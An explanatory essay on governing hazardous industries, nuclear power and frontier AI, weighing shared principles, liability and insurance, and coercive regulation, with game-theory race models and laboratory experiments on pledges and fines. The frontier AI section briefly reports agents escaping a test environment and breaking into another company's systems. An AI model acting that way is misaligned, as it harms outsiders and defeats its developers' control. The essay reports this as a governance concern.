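# Shared principles, enforceable interests and coercion in governing hazardous technologies, from nuclear power to AI

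## Three ways to constrain a hazardous industry

In some industries, a single accident can injure many people who never dealt with the firm that caused it. Nuclear power is the standard example, and many policy writers now include the development of advanced artificial intelligence. People have long disagreed about how to keep such firms careful. Some trust in principles that the members of an industry come to share. Others argue that firms take care when carelessness harms their own interests, and that courts, insurers and governments have to make sure it does.

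An industry is high-consequence when serious accidents are rare, most of the damage falls on outsiders, and those outsiders cannot easily judge how safe a firm is. Together these features keep customers from disciplining a firm as they would an ordinary business. A restaurant that poisons its customers soon loses them. A badly run reactor may go thirty years without a serious accident, and a well-run one may have an accident through bad luck, so the public learns little about a reactor's safety from its record. People who live downwind are often not the plant's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. They also cannot inspect the plant, and most would not know what to look for if they could.

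### Principles, interests and coercion

It helps to consider three ways to constrain a hazardous industry, rather than the two that public argument usually offers, self-regulation and government. In an invented case, a valve in a reactor's cooling system has begun to stick.

Shared principles can constrain a hazardous industry. These are norms that its members profess and may follow without any outside penalty. For example, a control-room operator might report a faulty valve even though nobody else would have found out and the plant will lose several days of output during the repair.

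Now suppose the operator keeps quiet, but an engineer sent by the plant's insurer finds the valve, and the insurer raises the premium until the plant replaces it. Managers who don't care about their neighbours still have a reason to replace the valve if it costs less than the higher premium. The restraint here comes from an enforceable interest, which is self-interest that a mechanism such as liability, insurance or loss of market access ties to safety.

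In a third version, a government inspector finds the fault and the regulator closes the plant until someone fixes it. This is coercive regulation, in which the state sets rules and backs them with inspection, fines, withdrawal of a licence, shutdown or prosecution.

Insurance and regulation both depend on the state, since a liability verdict is worth nothing without a court to enforce it, and people who favour "making safety pay" often conflate the two. But a firm may decide to pay the insurer's price and keep a bad valve, whereas a closure order leaves it no such choice. Fines fall between the two, and a fine smaller than the repair bill works as a price, whatever the statute calls it. The arrangements also require different knowledge. An insurer must be able to estimate a risk and an inspector must be able to recognise a fault, while an honest operator needs no outsider's expertise. This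 makes relying on principles attractive, but it also leaves outsiders with no way of knowing about operators who stay silent about faults.

Self-regulation, in which an industry sets and oversees rules for its own members, differs from shared principles because it can also appeal to members' interests. An industry body may simply publish a code. The pledge that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is close to this, since it sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). But an industry body could also expel members or publish their failings, which would give them an interest in complying.

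### The regulator and the reviewers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the coercive one of two American nuclear bodies that come up often in this debate. Congress created it in 1974 out of part of the Atomic Energy Commission to oversee the commercial nuclear industry but not promote it, and it opened in January 1975. The president nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The agency licenses reactor designs and operators, oversees construction and operation, inspects plants and imposes civil penalties. Its investigations can also lead to criminal penalties. Even so, the NRC holds that the primary responsibility for safety lies with the companies it licenses. Those companies ran 94 reactors at 54 sites in March 2025, supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research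 Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025).

The NRC's rules and staffing are changing. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and new procedures for contested licensing cases, with strict deadlines, apply to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Experienced staff have been leaving, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The agency maintains that its reviews remain independent and its safety standards unchanged. But its power to close plants is useful only if it has inspectors who know when to use it, so a reference to "the NRC model" should specify the year.

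The commission also promotes safety culture, though it reminds the firms it oversees that its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* "is not a regulation". The statement defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit themselves "to emphasize safety over competing goals". More loosely, it is whatever leads people to put safety first even when work is behind schedule. The statement lists nine traits, including a questioning attitude and a workplace where staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The commission had already issued a policy on raising concerns in 1996, after managers at the Millstone power station retaliated against whistleblowers. It later revised its inspection system to detect weak safety culture, after the reactor vessel head at another plant, Davis-Besse, had deteriorated. Even an operator who reports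 a sticking valve unprompted, a clear case of acting on principle, may therefore be relying on a government agency to deter managers from retaliating.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. It is a non-profit body in Atlanta with about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry. The utilities fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, describes it as a "self-regulator" that helps the industry reach standards it has set for itself, above legal requirements. Its best-known tool is peer review, in which experts from other firms inspect a plant.

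The usual explanation for why utilities go to such trouble over one another's plants is that bad performance by one firm would destroy public confidence in all of them. David G. Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on an INPO advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Three Mile Island had shown this. INPO's web page *Learn About Us* describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". Collective reputation is the public trust that all firms in an industry share and that one firm's accident can wipe out.

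Firms have a real interest in their industry's reputation, but that interest alone does not keep each firm careful. A utility that skimps on maintenance keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so it can free ride on the caution of others. A shared reputation therefore gives firms a reason to build a mechanism that holds each of them to account, but it does not guarantee that they will build a good one.

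Peer review is one such mechanism, and it mixes all three kinds of restraint. The reviewers bring professional standards that no statute requires and rely on colleagues to care about them. Their findings also affect the utilities' interests, because the chief executives expect INPO to be demanding and know that an accident at another utility would hurt them. The state is involved as well. INPO accredits the utilities' training programmes, and the NRC checks every year that the accreditation process satisfies a federal training rule. Place told Gallier that the regulator gains confidence when it knows INPO is already working on a problem. The two bodies also worked together on the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), prepared for an international treaty on reactor safety. It is hard to credit INPO's record to shared principles alone when a federal agency works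 beside it, or to the agency alone when the utilities pay for a second set of critics.

### What is dangerous about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its hazards fall roughly into three groups. The simplest is misuse, in which a person uses a model to break into computer networks or to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. Ramos's *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* reports that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The third is accidents at scale, which can happen without malicious intent or loss of control. Developers sell the same model to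 many customers, and agents write and run code for users, so one flaw can do damage in thousands of places on the same day. The companies acknowledge much of this. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that the White House pledge covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

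Frontier AI fits the definition of a high-consequence industry fairly well. The break-in at Hugging Face affected an outsider, and outsiders cannot easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one. But loss-of-control incidents are not especially rare. Ramos notes that the break-in was not the first such incident and that other laboratories besides OpenAI have had them. The industry has had a growing number of small failures, though the catastrophe that people fear has no precedent.

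AI is often compared with nuclear technology, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon is a narrow one, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. The first objection is weaker when AI is compared with civil nuclear power stations, which companies also run as businesses and which have everyday safety problems. The disagreement about risks matters more. Nobody doubts that a reactor core can melt, but well-informed people still disagree about how a frontier model would cause a disaster and how likely that is.

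Governing AI also requires distinguishing restraint on developing a technology from restraint on using it. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is restraint on use. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) paraphrases the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the next day that its pacing "sometimes includes not training a model". That is restraint on development, which outsiders find much harder to verify because a model that was never trained leaves nothing to inspect. The distinction is reasonably clear for reactors, since a design on paper exposes nobody to radiation and a regulator can review it long before anyone loads fuel. It is less clear for AI, because a model can do harm while its makers are still testing it. The agents that reached Hugging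 Face got out of a test environment, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late.

There is little evidence that restraining development has worked in the nuclear field either. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Hatz cites a historical study that judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous at best.

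### What the rival camps hold

Defenders of shared principles argue that the people who understand a new technology mostly work for the firms that build it, so rules written by outsiders will be clumsy. They add that professionals who have absorbed a norm will apply it where no inspector is looking. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* makes a similar case for AI self-regulation, on the grounds that nobody in government can or should work out the rules, so the companies will have to do it together.

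Advocates of enforceable interests doubt that norms survive intense competition. They argue that if a firm keeps the profits from moving fast while the public bears the losses, well-meaning people inside it will eventually be overruled. If liability or insurance makes the firm pay for the harm it causes, they say, caution will be in its financial interest.

Advocates of coercive regulation think companies should not be allowed to take some risks, however much they would pay. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, calls for mandatory testing of advanced AI and truly independent supervision. She cites the social media company Meta, which concealed evidence of harm to children while running self-governance schemes that seemed to her designed to head off government scrutiny.

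In practice people combine these positions. Khan wants liability suits as well as new statutes. In City Journal's essay, the law professor Aram Gavoor says that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". That is a large concession, because it makes self-regulation depend on a credible threat that the state will step in if the industry fails.

Both sides can cite the history of regulation. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, points out that governments almost always act after the damage is plain. Physicians had identified black lung in coal miners by the middle of the nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. The column criticizes AI executives who welcome only the regulation they have designed. But a believer in shared principles could use the same dates to argue that, because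 the state may act a century late, something else has to protect miners in the meantime. A supporter of regulation could reply that nothing else protected them from black lung.

### Why no single study can settle it

Counting accidents is unlikely to resolve these questions, because serious accidents are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one occurs in every 10,000 years of reactor operation. The 94 American reactors together accumulate 1,880 such years in two decades, and have about an 83 per cent chance of avoiding a serious accident in that time. If a reform halved the accident rate, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. Two decades without a serious accident are therefore likely whether or not the reform worked, and only about 1.1 times as likely if it did.

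Researchers can count smaller events instead. In 2020, INPO set a goal of halving what it calls "consequential events" within ten years, because it regards them as precursors of worse ones. Place says the industry has beaten its target every year. This is encouraging and far better than having no data, but the industry is measuring its own performance, and the count is informative about disasters only if they develop from the kind of event INPO counts.

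The other obstacle is that every real industry mixes the three kinds of restraint. The NRC was already four years old when the utilities founded INPO, so American peer review has never operated without a regulator in the background. There are also hardly any unreviewed plants left for comparison, because INPO's global counterpart helps to review nearly every reactor in the world, as Victor notes in the Los Angeles Times. In industries where safety programmes are voluntary, the more careful firms may join first, and the programme then gets credit for a difference that existed before it began, which statisticians call a selection effect. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a promise from that of a fine quite cleanly, but they use games played for small stakes rather than real reactors.

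## What theory predicts about pledges and penalties

Economists can illustrate the problem behind peer review, liability and inspection with a simple example in which five firms run hazardous plants. Each firm can take a precaution that costs it $10 million and saves every firm in the industry, itself included, $3 million, because an accident at one plant hurts them all. If all five act, each spends $10 million, saves $15 million and comes out $5 million ahead. But a firm that acts alone saves only $3 million, so it loses $7 million.

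| Other firms that take the precaution | Result for a firm that takes it | Result for a firm that skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |

A firm is better off by 7 if it skips the precaution, however many of the others take it. But if all five skip it, each ends up with 0 instead of the 5 it would get if they all took it. These figures leave out the neighbours' losses, which don't affect the firms' payoffs until somebody makes the firms pay for them.

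### Promises among rivals

Suppose the five firms sign a pledge. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." In this example, he is right about firms that meet only once and care only about money, because skipping the precaution is worth 7 both before and after they sign.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to provide what all their members want, while a small group may succeed because one member has enough at stake to pay for it alone. If one company buys four of the five plants, a precaution at any of them still costs 10 but now saves the company 12, so it will act at all four without a pledge or a penalty. The firm that owns the fifth plant saves 12 from those four precautions together and spends nothing. Olson expected this too, and described it as the "exploitation"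 of the great by the small.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found groups that cooperated better than the theories of Hobbes or Olson predict. *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of shared fisheries, forests and water supplies, describes communities that kept to their own rules for generations. Members could negotiate the rules, watch one another and punish breaches, often with penalties that began small and rose for repeat offenders. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) apply her reasoning to modern industries, where the shared resource is a reputation.

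The five firms could imitate Ostrom's communities if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm takes the precaution as long as all the others do, and all of them stop taking it for good after the first breach. A firm that cheats then gets 12 once instead of 5 every year. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values next year's money at 7/12 (about 58 per cent) or more of this year's. If a breach stays hidden for two years, the threshold rises to about 76 per cent. Most companies value next year's money more highly than that, so self-regulation looks quite feasible in theory.

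This approach has two problems. Fishermen can see one another's boats, but a utility cannot see inside a rival's plant unless the rival lets it in, and breaches that stay hidden for ten years are much harder to deter. The threat is also odd in a hazardous industry, because firms would punish carelessness at one plant by being careless at all five. A penalty aimed at the offender would be better. But, as Barnett and King point out, antitrust law often forbids industry bodies to control and punish their members, so firms that want such a penalty may need the state to impose it.

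### Fines, damages and firms that cannot pay

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) sets out the standard theory of deterrence, in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a firm that skips the precaution pays a fine F with probability p, it complies when pF ≥ 7. The fine must therefore be at least 7 if inspectors catch every breach, and at least 70 if they catch one in ten. Because inspectors are expensive and large fines cost little more to collect than small ones, Becker's reasoning favours heavy fines and few inspectors. It assumes that firms know the odds, that they treat a small chance of a large loss the same as a certain loss of equal expected value, and that they can pay the fine.

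The last assumption often fails. A firm with assets of only 50 cannot lose more than 50, however large the fine. When inspectors catch one breach in ten, its expected penalty is at most 5, which is less than the precaution's cost of 7, so it skips the precaution. Raising the fine from 70 to 700 would not change this. The regulator has to raise the probability of detection instead, to at least 0.14, because 0.14 × 50 = 7.

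Limited assets weaken liability even more because a court awards damages only after an accident. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 years of operation, the firm with assets of 50 faces expected damages of 0.005 a year but saves 7 by skipping the precaution. An inspector can find the missing precaution in any year, even without an accident.

Steven Shavell, an economist of law, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two favour liability. Firms usually know more than a regulator about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, and court costs arise only when harm occurs. The other two favour regulation. Some firms cannot pay for all the harm they might do, and some victims will never sue, because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. Shavell concluded that society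 should generally use both, but his theory does not establish how much weight each consideration should get. The harm from a large AI accident could easily exceed what a developer can pay, which favours regulation, but developers also know far more than any government about their own models, which favours liability.

Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem because premiums are due every year. An insurer that could see whether the firm had taken the precaution could charge 7 more if it had not, and even a poor firm would then take it. But the insurer must be able to estimate the risk and must expect to pay for the harm. Where the law caps liability, as nuclear law does in many countries, the premium reflects harm only up to the cap.

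### What conscience adds, and what a fine may take away

So far the managers of the five firms have cared only about money. Suppose that breaking a pledge also troubles them, and that they would give up an amount g to avoid it. The pledge now holds when pF + g ≥ 7. If g = 6 and the expected fine is 2, neither the principle nor the penalty is enough alone, but together they make 8 and the pledge holds.

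A fine may also change how managers think about the rule. They may come to see the fine as a price, and feel that a firm which pays it has done nothing wrong. If the fine cuts g from 6 to 3, the total drops to 5, the pledge fails, and the firms have less reason to comply than they did without the fine. Economists call this crowding out, and experimenters have measured it. An expected fine of 4 would restore the pledge even with g at 3. A fine backfires only when its expected value is smaller than the drop in g it causes, so this is mainly a risk with token penalties.

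Firms also differ in how much conscience they have. If g is 8 at four firms and 0 at the fifth, the four keep the pledge and gain 2 each, while the fifth breaks it, gains 12 and can use the money to undercut them. If the regulator trusts all five, nothing stops the fifth from breaking the pledge, but threatening them all risks weakening the other four's own motive to keep it.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed handling such a mixture with a pyramid of enforcement. The regulator starts at the base with every firm, using persuasion. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally its withdrawal, and it moves back down if the firm reforms. The regulator doesn't need to know beforehand which firms are honest, because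 their responses will show it. Most cases should end at the base, but only if firms believe that the regulator can and will reach the top.

The pyramid assumes that regulator and firm will deal with each other many times, that the regulator can tell real cooperation from pretense, and that society can withstand the first breach. The last assumption is a problem for hazardous technologies, because the first serious lapse might be a catastrophe. The regulator would then have no time to escalate penalties, so it makes more sense to demand proof of safety before the firm starts up. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that friendly, repeated dealings can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry. They wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations.

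None of this explains where conscience comes from. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, took up that question for AI in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then dozens of organisations had published AI ethics codes, whose principles had converged on something like those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty, while developers answer to employers whose interests may conflict with the public's. Doctors can also draw on a long professional history for standards of good conduct, and on tested methods, such as ethics committees, for turning principles into decisions. And a doctor who betrays a patient can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. In the terms of the example, medicine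 has both a high g and a high pF, and copying its code does not give AI development either.

Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that high-level principles have most of their effect slowly, by shaping the culture of a field. If Seger is right, a new code's failure to bind anyone in its first years is not a strong objection to it, although a dangerous technology may not leave that much time. Another reply is that AI could build licensing boards and professional duties, as medicine had to. Mittelstadt would probably agree, having recommended licences for developers of high-risk systems. The argument against relying on principles was also aimed at broad words like "fairness", whose meaning people dispute, and a promise not to release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is much more definite.

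The lack of sanctions is a harder objection to answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the commitments AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a later summit in Seoul, and rates them "failing" on four of six criteria of legitimate governance. Companies can revise their commitments unilaterally, and no body requires them to justify their safety decisions.

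### Self-regulation to keep the law away

Firms may also restrain themselves to avoid a law that would be worse for them. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. If they do, both sides lobby the government, which then sets a standard. Firms often do best by cutting just enough pollution that lobbying is no longer worthwhile for consumers. The easier it is for consumers to organise, the more firms must cut. Under certain conditions, both sides end up better off than under a law because neither has to pay for lobbying.

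Because the threat of legislation falls on the whole industry, firms can again free ride. Suppose a law would cost each of the five firms 20, and the legislature will pass it with probability one half if any firm skips the precaution. A firm that expects the other four to comply will comply too, because skipping saves 7 but brings an expected cost of 10. A firm that expects another to skip will also skip, because complying would cost it 7 without making the law less likely. Universal compliance and universal neglect are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. An industry body that inspects its members and reports on them can help even if it punishes nobody. If the legislature would overlook a single firm's neglect, each firm would prefer to be the one that skips.

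Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also assume that consumers can observe what the firms have done, which is sometimes true of pollution. Where outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has taken a precaution or only announced it, announcing it may prevent legislation as effectively as taking it, and for much less money.

### When the firms are racing

In the five-firm example, a precaution costs a fixed sum. For an AI developer, it may also slow the developer down, and whoever finishes first may take most of the market. Several groups of theorists have modeled such a race.

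*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that many later ones build on. Developers advance in rounds towards a large prize. In each round a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is faster. A developer who wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more, and the model tracks which strategies spread.

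In a short race, the prize is far larger than any income earned along the way. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, two unsafe developers are together better off than two safe ones, because they reach the prize sooner, unless the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one, and this extra reward means unsafe development keeps spreading until the risk passes 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these two figures the dilemma zone, where the developers would all do better in a safe race but end up in an unsafe one. Regulation raises welfare in this zone. At higher risks developers are careful without it, and at lower risks it makes them worse off. With more than two developers, the upper boundary rises, so the case for regulation applies to a wider range of risks. In a long race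 with a distant prize, the results partly reverse, and some developers in the model are too cautious.

A 30 per cent risk of disaster falls below the dilemma zone, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. They call it that because welfare in the model means the average payoff of the racers, who lose only their winnings in a disaster. A variant spreads the loss to the other racers, but no version includes bystanders. The model gives good reason to think that private incentives fail over some range of risk, but it doesn't support leaving lower risks alone in an industry where outsiders suffer most of the harm.

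The same group then added pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which lets two developers agree before the race to work safely. A developer that signs and then cheats is slowed down, either by the other party, which loses some of its own speed by punishing, or by an outside institution. Refusing to sign carries no penalty. Developers still sign in much of the dilemma zone, because the successful signatories work safely only with other signatories and race unsafely against anyone else, so a developer that stays out gains no lead over them.

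The five firms could copy this with a pledge that lapses unless all of them sign. Each would then be choosing between 5 and 0, and would sign as long as cheating was penalized. But the threat to let the pledge lapse is weak, because if one firm stays out, the other four still gain 2 each by going ahead. A firm that foresees this can stay out and gain 12. If a second firm leaves, the remaining three would lose 1 each and give up, so the most likely outcome is four signatories and one free rider.

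Han and colleagues found that these pledges did better than punishing all unsafe work, in part because blanket punishment suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone. That part of the result again leaves out the effects on bystanders. The model also assumes a short race between two developers in which each can see what the other does. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway. "Voluntary" in this model means that developers choose whether to sign, but those who sign can be punished for breaking their word. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that a pledge without penalties, like the one at the White House, would work.

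People don't play the race quite as the theory suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 online participants play it in pairs. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more per round, but a winner who had made them could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had made one in the previous round. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had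 failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. If they hold up, increasing what a developer would lose in a disaster may do less for safety than assuring it that its rivals are being careful.

### Does a shared catastrophe restrain anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible shared risk would not by itself restrain competitors in a race. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AI system that could match or exceed people at every mental task. The first to deploy takes almost everything, and a failure ruins both. A player faces the same ruin whether it deploys or lets its rival go first, so the size of the ruin doesn't affect its choice. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, but it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though the gamble is a losing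 one.

Tan's remedies are to share the prize or to make whoever deployed liable for a catastrophe. The liability has to reach twice the loss that each player suffers, which is the limited-assets problem at its most extreme, since no company could pay for the ruin of everyone. Tan grants that nobody could enforce the claim after an existential disaster. But a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be total or merely very expensive, so Tan thinks the prospect of paying for the lesser failure deters both. That seems right, though it deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) responds to Tan with a voluntary scheme that would use the race's profits to fund faster safety research.

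Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two profit-seeking firms continually choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm advances beyond what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can keep pace with safety knowledge without government involvement. In between, both patterns are stable, much as with the five firms under threat of a law. In one numerical example from this middle range, the leader would lose only about 1.5 per cent of its payoff by slowing down for a rival that never slows, but that is enough to keep it racing.

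Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model too, as it did with the five firms' hidden breach. If firms use new AI models internally for some time before releasing them, a cheat can build a lead before its rival notices, and in part of the middle range restraint survives only when that delay is short. This is a reason to require companies to disclose what they have built. The low-risk result is more worrying, because "low" refers only to the risk to the firms, which may race even when the danger to everyone else is considerable.

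Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh largely because they make different assumptions about what happens to the firm that falls behind. In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, so waiting is pointless. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firm that is behind keeps earning money and can catch up, which gives both firms something to protect. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a failure exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference in results to timing, because the players in that model choose before the race begins rather than during it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that most existing models assume that the winner takes all, which may not be true of AI development.

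Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on these forces. Three laboratories share the danger, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit. Left to race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule setting a common pace to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If one laboratory adopted that pace alone, its rivals would slow only a little and the chance would fall to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each signatory would gain by breaking it.

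Gan applies the model to the White House pledge, which calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would drop to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would respond by racing harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

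These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories race as fast as they do in that scenario. If the chance starts at 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. The result also depends on safety research progressing during the extra time. If it made no progress, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and the laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

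The race models largely agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Both results are consistent with Olson's argument about group size. A government that acted on these results would allow mergers among the companies it most wants to restrain. Gan's model leaves out consumers, so it cannot be used to estimate how much those mergers would harm them.

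## Behavioural experiments on promises, codes and fines

Hobbes's remark about covenants and swords is a prediction about how people behave. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested it with a laboratory game in which some groups could only talk, some could only punish, and some could do both.

Eight players shared a resource that worked like a fishery. In every round each player received 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between the shared resource and a safe investment with a fixed return. The shared resource paid well when the group used it lightly and badly when everyone crowded in. The group did best by putting in 36 tokens altogether, but players who each looked after their own earnings would put in 64 and get only 39 per cent of the best joint return. A session lasted at most an hour and a half and paid each player $15 to $25. Ostrom (2002), in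 *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, summarises the results. These are for the 25-token game, where the temptation to overuse the resource was stronger:

| What the group could do | Return, as % of the best possible | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fine, but not talk | 37 | 9 |
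| Talk once, with fines the experimenters imposed | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once, with fines the group voted for | 93 | 90 |

Talk alone more than doubled the return, although the players made their choices anonymously afterwards and their agreements lacked the enforcement that Hobbes thought necessary. But the players kept their promises less reliably as the temptation to break them grew. Groups that could talk before every round earned 99 per cent of the best possible return when each player had 10 tokens, and 73 per cent when each had 25.

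The fines worked badly when players could not talk. Players could pay a fee to fine anyone who seemed to be taking too much, and they did this so often that the fees and fines exceeded the gains from extra cooperation. Groups that talked and then voted for fines did best, but because they chose the fines themselves, part of their success may be a selection effect. When the experimenters imposed the fines, groups kept 67 per cent, better than with one conversation alone but no better than with talking before every round.

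Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir tested whether talk, when nobody has to keep a promise, matters only because it helps players work out the best strategy. Players were told the best strategy, and their behaviour changed for one round and then went back to what it had been. Ostrom concludes that conversation also lets people make an agreement, come to trust one another and scold the group when someone breaks it. The scolding had some effect even though players in the talk-only games saw only the group's total and did not know who had cheated.

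Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that experimenters have since reproduced the effects of talk and of costly sanctions in various games. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reported that talk again worked better than penalties when players moved around a computerised landscape gathering tokens. Pledges don't always help, though. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* tested emissions pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation, both separately and together. One possible reason the pledges failed is that people communicate much less by announcing a target than by discussing and settling who will do what. If so, most corporate pledges are closer to those in the climate game than to the discussions in Ostrom's.

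### Who will pay to punish

In the theory of self-regulation, punishing a cheat is a burden that each firm would rather leave to the others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish cheats anyway. Players in groups of four each decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid every member 0.4, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. Players then saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Punishing brought them no material benefit, but they punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard.

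In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) pooled this result with others, for a total of 187 measured effects from 76 papers, most of them on groups of about four people. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Fehr and Gächter's punishment raised contributions by 1.65 standard deviations in groups that stayed together and by 1.35 in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round. Across all the studies, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70, meaning the average person facing punishment cooperated more than about 76 per cent of those who did not face it. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51, and the difference could be due to chance.

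Their comparisons found no clear difference in effect between punishment by the players and punishment by the experimenter, which gives neither industry bodies nor governments an advantage in principle as regulators. Among games like Fehr and Gächter's, punishment worked better when the same people kept meeting, as the few firms in a concentrated industry do.

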